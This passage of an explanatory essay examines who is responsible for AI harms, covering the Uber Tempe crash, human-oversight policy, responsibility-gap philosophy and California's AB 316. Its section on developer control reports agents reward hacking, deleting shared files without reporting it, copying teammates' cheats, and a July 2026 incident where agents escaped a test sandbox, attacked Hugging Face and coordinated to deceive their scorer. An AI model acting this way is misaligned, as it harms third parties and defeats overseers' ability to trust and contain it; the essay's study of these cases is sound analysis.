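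Prosecutors divided the responsibility much more sharply. The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with Uber, on a public safety campaign according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. In a letter to Maricopa's county attorney, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Jones Day noted that Polk's office gave no reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the obstacle was the evidence or the difficulty of convicting a company.

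According to Meyer's *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death* (2019), Polk also recommended further investigation of Vasquez, including an expert analysis of what someone in the driver's seat should have been able to see. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Safety advocates objected that her employer, the carmaker and the designer of the road faced no charges, Streetsblog reported in *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

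Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes the probation, the offence can become a misdemeanour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber's procedures also required her to monitor the software, hold her hands and foot ready over the controls, and record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her conduct with the company's.

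Uber settled with Herzberg's family and reorganised its safety work, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests. The NTSB also published Uber's failings in detail, so the blame displaced onto Vasquez was mainly criminal. She was at fault for looking away, but no criminal court ever examined Uber's fault in running tests where one person looking away for five seconds could be enough to kill someone.

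### When the law requires someone to watch

Governments increasingly require the kind of human supervisor that Uber chose to rely on. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, examined 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used in government. The policies assume that people can supervise these systems, but Green found that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask. Such policies can make a faulty system look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for it. In a related article, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warned against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure.

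Suppose the invented online shop responds to the deleted account by making a support worker approve every deletion. If the agent proposes 2,000 deletions a month and five are wrong, the worker has to find one mistake in every 400 requests. A worker who approved them all without reading them would be right 99.75 percent of the time and would finish sooner. When the agent wrongly deletes another account, the shop can truthfully say that an employee approved the deletion.

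UnitedHealth has already used this kind of defence by pointing to its human reviewers. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that a mandatory review step often works as a "liability shield". They identify three things an overseer needs to review a system's actions properly. The overseer needs to know what the system proposes, why, which data it used and whether anyone can undo the action. The overseer also needs enough time to assess this before the system acts, and the authority to refuse, which engineers should build into the system itself because the software may be able to ignore a written instruction.

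Companies and agencies buy these systems to work faster, so time for human review is often the first thing they cut. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's example of people reviewing Gmail account bans, who have many cases and a tight schedule. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that American policymakers are nevertheless making human review their default safeguard for AI in government.

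Tempe suggests a fourth requirement, which is that the overseer has a bearable workload and somebody checks that the oversight is working. Vasquez could see the road, had perhaps two to four seconds and could take control by touching the wheel or brake, so her supervision was fairly real by Medsker and Virmani's criteria. But Uber had not given her a task that an ordinary person could keep doing attentively, alone, for hours.

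Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties fall on companies, so a company that gave a reviewer no real chance to catch errors could not easily satisfy them by pointing to the reviewer. According to Medsker and Virmani, however, the EU has moved to delay meaningful enforcement until 2027 or 2028.

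Neither article sets a minimum time for review. Article 14 addresses complacency mainly by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this bias. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those given ChatGPT advice with deliberately inserted errors made less accurate diagnoses than those given correct advice, although they were free to ignore it.

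Overseers can also be blamed for disagreeing with a machine. In another 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the machine even when it seems wrong, which defeats the purpose of having a doctor check it.

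Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The shop might test this by slipping known errors into the support worker's queue and counting how many the worker catches. If the worker missed most of them, the shop would know that the approval step did little to protect customers, and a court could later ask why the shop had relied on it.

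### When the AI absorbs the blame

Blame can also shift from a person to the machine. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung borrowed Elish's term for a 2020 study, *AI as a moral crumple zone*, in which people talked through either a standard messaging app or one that offered AI-generated replies to choose from. When a conversation went badly, participants with the AI version assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. When it went well, they gave the AI little credit. The AI's suggestions also increased trust between the people talking.

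Similarly, Carro and Lagnado found that participants blamed Henry Brown less for a bank hacking that his AI had chosen. But a failed conversation is a minor harm, and participants in the conversation study were judging someone they had just been talking to. They may have welcomed an explanation that spared the other person. They also had no need to punish anyone, whereas a prosecutor has to charge a person or a company because courts cannot sentence software.

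That difference may partly explain why the first headlines in Tempe blamed the car but the legal system eventually blamed the driver. Both kinds of displacement can help the same company, because if the public blames the software and prosecutors blame the operator, neither is asking who removed the second employee. Uber escaped that question only in part, largely because an independent agency had the power and expertise to ask it.

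### Telling real fault from displaced blame

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" covers only people who take the blame for what a system did despite having had limited control over it. If it covered every operator who takes blame, it would explain nothing and would give careless people an excuse. Whether an operator's control was limited depends on what they could see and do, and on whether the organisation could reasonably expect an ordinary trained person to do it reliably.

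| Person blamed | Could they see the problem? | Could they act in time? | Could others reliably have done better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | No, the instruments misled them | Yes | Probably not with those instruments |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | Partly, through contradictory warnings | Yes, in theory | Uncertain, given how little they flew by hand |
| Therac-25 technicians | No | No | No |
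| Vasquez | Yes, if she had been watching | Probably | On one trip, yes; alone over many shifts, doubtful |
| A lawyer who cites a case that AI invented | Yes, by looking it up | Yes | Yes |

A lawyer who files a chatbot's false citations is the clearest example of someone who deserves the blame. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) mostly criticise companies for pushing responsibility onto users, for instance through the small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but they accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for false citations. A lawyer has a professional duty to check citations, can usually do so in minutes and chooses when to file the document. The chatbot's confident tone may have contributed to the error, but the lawyer could still have checked.

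Vasquez's case is harder because the last two columns conflict. Most people could put a phone away for one trip, and a failing is not automatically excused because it is common. Courts still punish drivers who kill someone while texting, though many drivers text. But Uber relied on hundreds of drivers to stay attentive over millions of miles, and it knew from its own records that some did not. Its infrequent checks found 18 violations, so the true number was probably higher. A company in that position can fairly discipline the driver it catches, but it should also expect the next driver to commit the same violation.

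An investigator can ask whether a typical colleague in the same job would have prevented the harm. If so, the operator's own conduct explains much of it. If the organisation had already seen several colleagues make the same mistake, replacing the operator would have changed little, and the investigator should look at who designed the job.

The measures an organisation takes after an accident are another clue, though a weaker one, because a sensible precaution may be obvious only in hindsight. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. These changes went beyond replacing the driver, which suggests that Vasquez's inattention was not the whole problem.

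## Whether a learned system can cause a harm that nobody chose

Moving blame from an operator to the people who designed the operator's job assumes that somebody earlier in the decision chain made a mistake. With a learned system, an investigator could review the whole chain and find only sensible choices, as in the version of the online shop's case where both companies had been careful. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such cases leave a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed. If there is such a gap, a company that says "nobody decided this" could be telling the truth.

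### The argument from control

The best-known argument for such gaps dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who knows the specification can predict the results of using it.
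3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, and a neural network stores what it has learned in a form that people cannot read.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control everything such a machine does.
5. When one of these unpredictable actions causes harm, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for it.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate responsibility for ordinary products. If someone burns down their own house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

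Matthias contrasts this with a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error where passengers will be waiting. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so society would face harms that its usual ideas of responsibility could not cover.

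Today's AI agents only partly resemble the lift, which keeps learning after it is sold. Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, so the lab in the invented case could test the same model that the shop would later use. But the model is as hard to interpret as Matthias's neural networks, and nobody could list every request it would misunderstand by inspecting its internal numbers.

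Matthias also points out that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they result from the method and not only from flaws in the product. This weakens the conclusion, because a manufacturer who knows that its lifts will make mistakes can predict that some passengers will wait too long, even if it cannot predict which executive will miss a meeting. It could therefore give the building's staff a way to call a lift themselves.

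Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely in exchange for more false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Matthias excuses the programmer if everyone clearly knows the program's limits beforehand, because society has then decided that the technology's benefits outweigh its risks. But in that case people chose which kind of error was more tolerable, so a healthy patient with a false diagnosis is harmed by their decision, even though it may well have been right.

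### Weapons, and four kinds of gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He imagined one that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, and that the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Nobody could meaningfully punish the weapon either, because it cannot suffer.

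Sparrow also held that an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. The gap is therefore a reason not to deploy the weapon. Commanders who deployed it anyway, knowing that nobody would be answerable for the deaths, could be blamed for that decision. The same reasoning applies to companies.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the debate had treated four different responsibility gaps as one. Matthias was concerned with one of them, the gap in culpability. The invented shop could have any of the four except the gap in public accountability, which concerns government bodies.

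| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone at the lab and the shop took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own part in the event to the people affected | A support worker who relied on the agent cannot tell the customer why her account disappeared |
| Public accountability | An explanation that officials owe to citizens | A benefits office uses a similar agent and cannot explain why it closed a claim |
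| Active responsibility | People who understand their duties in advance, and are able and willing to carry them out | The lab assumes the shop will add a confirmation step, and the shop assumes the model doesn't need one |

Even if nobody at the shop deserves blame, the shop can still owe the customer an explanation. A gap in active responsibility exists before any harm occurs, so companies can close it in advance, for instance by agreeing in the contract who will test deletions. An explanation that covers only the agent's output wrongly implies that all these questions are settled if nobody is to blame.

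### Whether a gap would matter

In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard argued that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising and imposing sanctions, and that some can be appropriate when others are not. The customer can demand an explanation from the shop and insist that it change the agent, even if nobody there deserves punishment. A defender of Matthias could accept this and reply that Matthias's argument was only about blame. Part of the dispute is about what "responsibility" covers.

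Peter Königs (2022) argued that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to specify more exactly when such gaps occur and explain why they would be bad. Strict liability can address the common fear that companies will take less care if nobody is to blame, because a company that has to pay even when it was not at fault has a reason to prevent the next accident. Companies could still lack that incentive if courts or regulators treated the absence of a culprit as a reason to do nothing.

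John Danaher (2022) argued that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody, as when a hospital has two dying patients and one ventilator. Danaher thinks it can be reasonable to hand some of these choices to a machine, to spare people the burden of having made them. The argument does not extend to the shop, which could have protected its customer at little cost and without wronging anyone. Even in the hospital, somebody would have to choose to use the machine and decide what it should aim for.

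In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges argue that blaming an AI system can make sense because it can serve many of the same functions as blaming a person. A customer who condemns the shop's agent might, for example, be insisting that nobody should treat six years of records so carelessly. Altehenger and Menges regard these functions as a reason to extend blame to AI systems, though other reasons could outweigh it.

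One such reason would be that blaming the agent lets the shop escape blame, but in the experiments on public blame, participants who blamed the machine more did not reliably blame the company less. A greater difficulty is that the agent cannot sincerely apologise, compensate the customer or change its own permissions, so blaming it changes nothing unless someone at the shop or the lab responds.

### One deletion and many like it

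The argument from control is most convincing when applied to a single output, such as the loss of one customer's account on a particular Tuesday. Hilbert's many-sided die suggests a reply, since its maker cannot foresee a roll but can know the odds. The lab and the shop could likewise foresee the type of output, and people can guard against a type without knowing when the next instance will occur. For example, a confirmation step protects every customer, including future ones.

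The result of this test depends on how broadly one describes the type of failure. If the type is "something goes wrong", every machine failure is foreseeable and nobody is excused. If it is "the agent deletes an account with six years of orders after misreading a request about an address", almost no failure is foreseeable. A description is useful if somebody could have used it to decide what to do. "The agent sometimes deletes the wrong account" is useful because it identifies the delete command as the thing to guard. "AI can be unpredictable" supports only general precautions, such as keeping backups and giving a new agent few permissions, though either would have saved the customer's order history.

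Matthias partly anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers, but calls this "a different point". Blame for a risk does differ from blame for the harm that results. Suppose the lab sells its model to two equally careless shops, and only one loses an account. The lab behaved just as badly in both sales, so a defender of the gap could blame it for the two risks but not for the lost account.

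When a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, most people blame the driver for the death, even though the driver could not have known who would be crossing the road and other drunk drivers got home safely that night. If that is fair, a lab that ignores a known danger should not escape blame for the resulting harm merely because its product learned the behaviour from data.

By the end of 2026, a company would have struggled to call destructive behaviour by an agent unforeseeable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public complaints, contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 622 of them, or 17.2 percent, as destructive actions. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than about a session where nothing went wrong, so the percentage doesn't measure how often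 agents destroy things, but the reports are enough to show that the danger was public knowledge.

Developers and governments had published warnings too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described models that broke the rules of its evaluations without being prompted to cheat. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions the company had observed in evaluations and in its own use of Claude.

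### How far developers control what a model learns

To control a type of behaviour, a developer needs some way to reduce it as well as the ability to foresee it. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's rate of *reward hacking*, or finding a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan had tested 20 models.

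*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one failure similar to the invented shop's, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates vary more than they should if cheating were simply something that learned systems do. They also vary between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent and its Claude Opus 5 in 14.1 percent. Training choices probably account for some of these differences, but Gray Swan's comparison does not identify which ones. The models also differ in size and general ability, and a more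 capable model may cheat less because it can finish more tasks honestly.

The ranking deserves less weight than the spread. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small gaps near the top could be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A model that behaves well in 25 test scenarios might still behave badly with a real shop's customer records.

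Even so, the comparison makes it harder for a developer to present frequent cheating as unavoidable, the excuse Nissenbaum criticised in the case of bugs. A lab whose model cheats in half its runs would have to explain why it released the model when competitors had got the rate below 5 percent.

This control is incomplete. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the same is true of the invented lab's model, the lab could teach it to ask before deleting a customer's account and later find that it deletes suppliers' records without asking.

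Unwanted lessons may spread more easily to other behaviour. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This can happen without anyone wanting the later behaviour. Developers are also finding it harder to catch such problems by reading what a model writes because, as Lindsey explains, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

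This evidence supports part of Matthias's argument, since developers cannot dictate everything a model learns. But a lab that knows its training may not carry over to new situations has more reason to test the model in the settings where customers will use it. Lindsey's team now investigates why models took particular unwanted actions, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. If these investigations succeed, "the model did it" will be less satisfactory as a final explanation.

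An incident from July 2026 shows how ordinary decisions can lead to unexpected actions. By Faisal's account, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped the offline environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose the attack, but people there chose to run the test and to trust an environment that failed to isolate the agents.

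How a deployer arranges its agents can matter as much as which model it uses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it.

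The cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again when given a new task and an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Matthias's lift became unpredictable because it kept changing after the sale. Vaid's experiments show that what a model reads in use can also change its behaviour a great deal. A lab that tests one agent at a time could miss this, and so could a shop that buys one support agent and later connects it to fifty more. A shop that sets up such a network now has less excuse for not expecting cheating to spread than it might have had before Vaid's experiments.

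Blaming one person can warn others not to do the same, but Vaid's results give little hope that blaming one present-day AI agent would warn other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, although a rejection notice is much milder than moral blame.

### How one study decided that developers were at fault

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to find out from the AI Incident Database how often developers' choices lead to harm outside the laboratory, which experiments on cheating do not show. They identified 286 workplace incidents and matched 214 of them to tasks on which they had surveyed workers and developers. Because one incident could involve several tasks, they counted 482 task occurrences.

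In the survey, workers chose the qualities an AI system should have for each task from 12 pairs of opposites, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. The researchers then used a language model to judge from the news reports which qualities each system had shown, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite quality. A system counted as misaligned if it had shown a quality that workers did not want and that quality had contributed to the incident. By that standard, misalignment contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or about 84 percent.

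To assign fault, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues compared the system's behaviour with what the developers had said they wanted. Suppose lawyers want a practical system for drafting documents, and an imaginative one causes an incident. If the surveyed developers had preferred an imaginative system for that task, the researchers attributed the failure to developers. If the developers had also preferred a practical one, the researchers attributed it to other causes. They reported that 73.6 percent of the misaligned task occurrences could be attributed to developers. (Their own counts, 293 out of 378, would give 78 percent.)

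The rule assumes that a developer's stated preference reveals a deliberate design choice, but the study gives little reason to believe this. The 197 developers were engineers in the United States recruited for a survey, and nothing indicates that they had built the systems in the incidents. Their answers show what such engineers tend to value, which may explain a pattern across the industry, but they cannot establish what the developers of a particular system decided.

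Even knowing the preferences of the right developers would not settle whether anyone chose the harm. In one incident, a South African legal team preparing an urgent court filing used a tool called Legal Genius AI, which produced non-existent case law. Someone who wants a drafting tool to be imaginative presumably wants new arguments, not invented judgments. A developer may be at fault for releasing a tool that invents cases, but the fault would lie in poor testing or a missing citation check, and the survey measured neither.

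The researchers closely read one case, Amazon's use of an automated system to manage its Flex delivery drivers. The system ended some drivers' contracts over delays that traffic or bad weather had caused. An engineer said that people inside Amazon considered Flex a great success, whose "benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". This statement concerns the actual system and suggests that people at the company knew it would harm some drivers, so it is better evidence for assigning responsibility than a survey of 197 engineers who may never have seen the software.

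Responsibility gaps might be found among the task occurrences that the study attributes to other causes. In these cases, workers and developers wanted the same qualities, but the system did not have them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggest that the technology may sometimes be incapable of what everyone wants from it. These cases could also include systems that a company bought for the wrong job, released too early or left unsupervised. The rule considers only the surveyed developers' preferences, so clearing those developers does not mean that nobody was at fault.

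### When "nobody decided this" is true

The claim that nobody chose a particular output of a learned system is nearly always accurate. Extending that claim to the whole harm is misleading unless nobody in the decision chain could reasonably have foreseen this type of harm and everyone had taken sensible precautions against the dangers they knew about.

A learned system can cause a harm that nobody chose. Suppose the shop had never given its agent a delete command. Asked to remove the old address, the agent merges the customer's account with an empty duplicate, and the shop's software unexpectedly keeps the empty one. The lab has tested the model thoroughly, the shop has tried out every command, and nobody has reported anything similar. It would be fair to say that nobody decided this, although the shop would still owe the customer an explanation and perhaps her £140. It would no longer be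 fair if the shop learned of this case, did nothing, and the same thing happened again.

The claim that nobody chose a harm is false when somebody chose the behaviour that caused it. If the shop's managers had told the agent to close inactive accounts and reduce storage costs, they would be responsible for the closures even though a program carried them out. The claim is also seriously misleading when people had a clear warning and did not act on it. The customer-service manager who closed the three complaints chose to leave the fault alone, though not to cause the fourth deletion.

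The lab's position is different because it had measured the risk and accepted it. The lab could honestly say, "We knew the model would sometimes delete the wrong records, and we judged the rate low enough to sell it." Whether that judgement was defensible depends on how often human support workers make the same mistake, whether the shop can reverse a deletion, how much a safer design would cost, and whether the lab warned the shop clearly or mentioned the error rate only deep in its documentation. People can reasonably disagree about the answer, but only if they know that the lab made a judgement.

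The company's public statement would look much the same in each of these cases. To tell them apart, an outsider needs internal records of what the lab and the shop knew before the deletion. A court can order a company to produce such records, even if the company argues that the AI acted alone.

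## How courts treat the claim that the AI acted alone

A company makes an *autonomy defence* when it argues in court that its AI caused the harm on its own. California has barred this argument since 1 January 2026, although the state's lawmakers could not find a company that had won with it. Most disputes depend on other questions, such as whether the company could have foreseen the harm and how much of it was someone else's fault. Sometimes the claimant argues that a machine made the decision, and the company responds that people made it.

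### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss. In a product liability case, the claimant usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm.

| What the claimant must prove | How "the AI did it" could get in the way | What the invented shop's customer could answer |
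|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company says it does not answer for what a separate agent does | The shop chose to let the agent handle her records |
| Breach | The model learned the behaviour, so nobody made a careless choice | The shop gave the agent a delete command with no confirmation step |
| Foreseeability | Nobody could have predicted this output | The lab had seen wrongful deletions in tests, and the shop had received three complaints |
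| Causation | The agent's own choice broke the link between the company's conduct and the loss | A confirmation step would probably have saved the account |
| Defect (product liability only) | The model worked as designed, and every learned system makes some errors | A design that deletes without asking was more dangerous than it needed to be |

The autonomy defence is mainly an argument about causation. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when an independent event, called a superseding cause, breaks the link between the carelessness and the harm. A builder who leaves a hole unfenced isn't liable if lightning strikes someone standing beside it, but is liable if a crowd jostles that person into the hole, because a fence would have guarded against that. A company that uses the autonomy defence has to persuade the court that its AI's action was a superseding cause, like the lightning.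 The shop would struggle to do this, because a confirmation step is meant to stop an agent from deleting the wrong account.

A defect is also hard to prove because every copy of a model is the same. The claimant can't point to one that differs from the others, as with a factory fault, and so has to show that the design itself is defective. In California, a claimant can do this by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or by showing that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The lab could argue that its model made fewer mistakes than human support workers. The customer might reply that the lab could have made the model safer by rewarding it for asking before it deleted anything.

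Some legal obstacles are unrelated to autonomy. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, over a teenager's suicide. Courts also generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability cases. A customer who lost only £140 in credit and some records would therefore do better to sue the shop for breach of contract.

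### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known example of an autonomy defence is from a Canadian small claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could book a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's actual policy required passengers to apply before flying, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to the correct policy.

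In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another.

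The case is famous for the phrase "separate legal entity", which appears to be the tribunal's own description of Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the decision at greater length than the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), and its excerpt shows the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, using the phrase for what the airline was "in effect" arguing. The Senate committee's analysis of the bill, which became California's ban, reproduces a BBC article that attributes the phrase to Air Canada.

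That argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, because employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside their duties, and the Assembly committee wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI might try the same argument. Air Canada could hardly have used it, because the chatbot existed to answer customers' questions.

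*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is limited evidence of how courts will treat more capable systems. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal held that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. This comparison works well for a wrong answer about fares but less well for an agent that deletes a database, because a web page takes no actions.

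### California bans the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The ban applies throughout the supply chain. *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the developer of the underlying model, a company that customises it, one that builds it into a product, and the business that deploys it. A deployer cannot use the defence even if it barely understood how the model worked. The word "used" also seems broad enough to include individuals, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool. Someone in Elish's moral crumple zone therefore can't claim that the AI acted alone either, but can still argue that the employer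 or the developer was at fault.

AB 316 defines AI as a system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Assembly committee read this definition to include both search engines and the most advanced models. The law's ban on the defense that the AI acted alone applies only to civil cases, so a similar law would not have affected the criminal prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez over the Uber crash in Tempe.

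Defendants keep every other defence. AB 316 specifically allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity shares the fault.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates the ban with an invented company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips recommended safety tests and never properly checks how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. Before AB 316, XYZ could have argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause of the crash. AB 316 bars that argument, so the pedestrian can win by proving the flaws in design or testing. XYZ can still try to reduce what it pays by arguing that the carmaker was partly to blame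 for leaving out a manual override.

### Why legislators banned a defence that nobody had won with

Supporters of AB 316 worried about who would pay injured people. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out in a letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance. If a court blamed the AI alone, the injured person would get nothing. The institute compared a company that blames its AI to a negligent dog owner who blames the dangerous dog.

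Supporters also thought the prospect of paying damages would make companies more careful, and they did not want to wait for courts to settle the matter. They noted that courts had taken 25 years to hold that ordinary product liability law applied to Amazon's marketplace.

The defence that an AI acted alone already looked very weak before AB 316. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "theoretical", found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted that it would succeed. Baker Botts called it "always legally questionable". According to the California Assembly, companies facing claims over AI had instead invoked free speech or Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content other people post, or had pointed to gaps in the claimant's proof. AB 316 still allows all of these arguments, so its main practical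 benefit may be to spare claimants from litigating a weak defence at length.

Two technology industry groups opposed the bill for different reasons. Chamber of Progress objected that legislators were restricting defendants' arguments before anyone had worked out when people could sue over AI. TechNet feared that the ban would create strict liability for any harm linked to AI. The Assembly committee answered that the bill did not change the grounds for holding a company liable.

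TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later accepted the bill's aim but warned that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved. On 2 September 2025 the Senate added the list of defences that would remain available. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that this change had removed the opposition, but *AB 316* (2025), from the California Senate Office of Senate Floor Analyses, still listed both groups as opponents that day. The Senate passed the bill 38–0 and the Assembly approved the amended version 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

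The amendment also left the law's main uncertainty unresolved. According to the Assembly's final analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the amended text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A company barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own may apparently still argue that nobody could have expected what it did.

Judges could reconcile these provisions of AB 316 by looking at how the company uses evidence that the agent was unpredictable. The company could use it to show that it had taken reasonable care, but could not admit to carelessness and then claim that the agent's final choice excused it. No court appears to have published a ruling applying AB 316 in its first eleven months, so this reading is untested. The law does not specify whether the ban covers harms that happened before 2026.

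### What the shop and the lab could still argue

Suppose the invented shop and lab were in California, and a court let the customer sue both of them for negligence.

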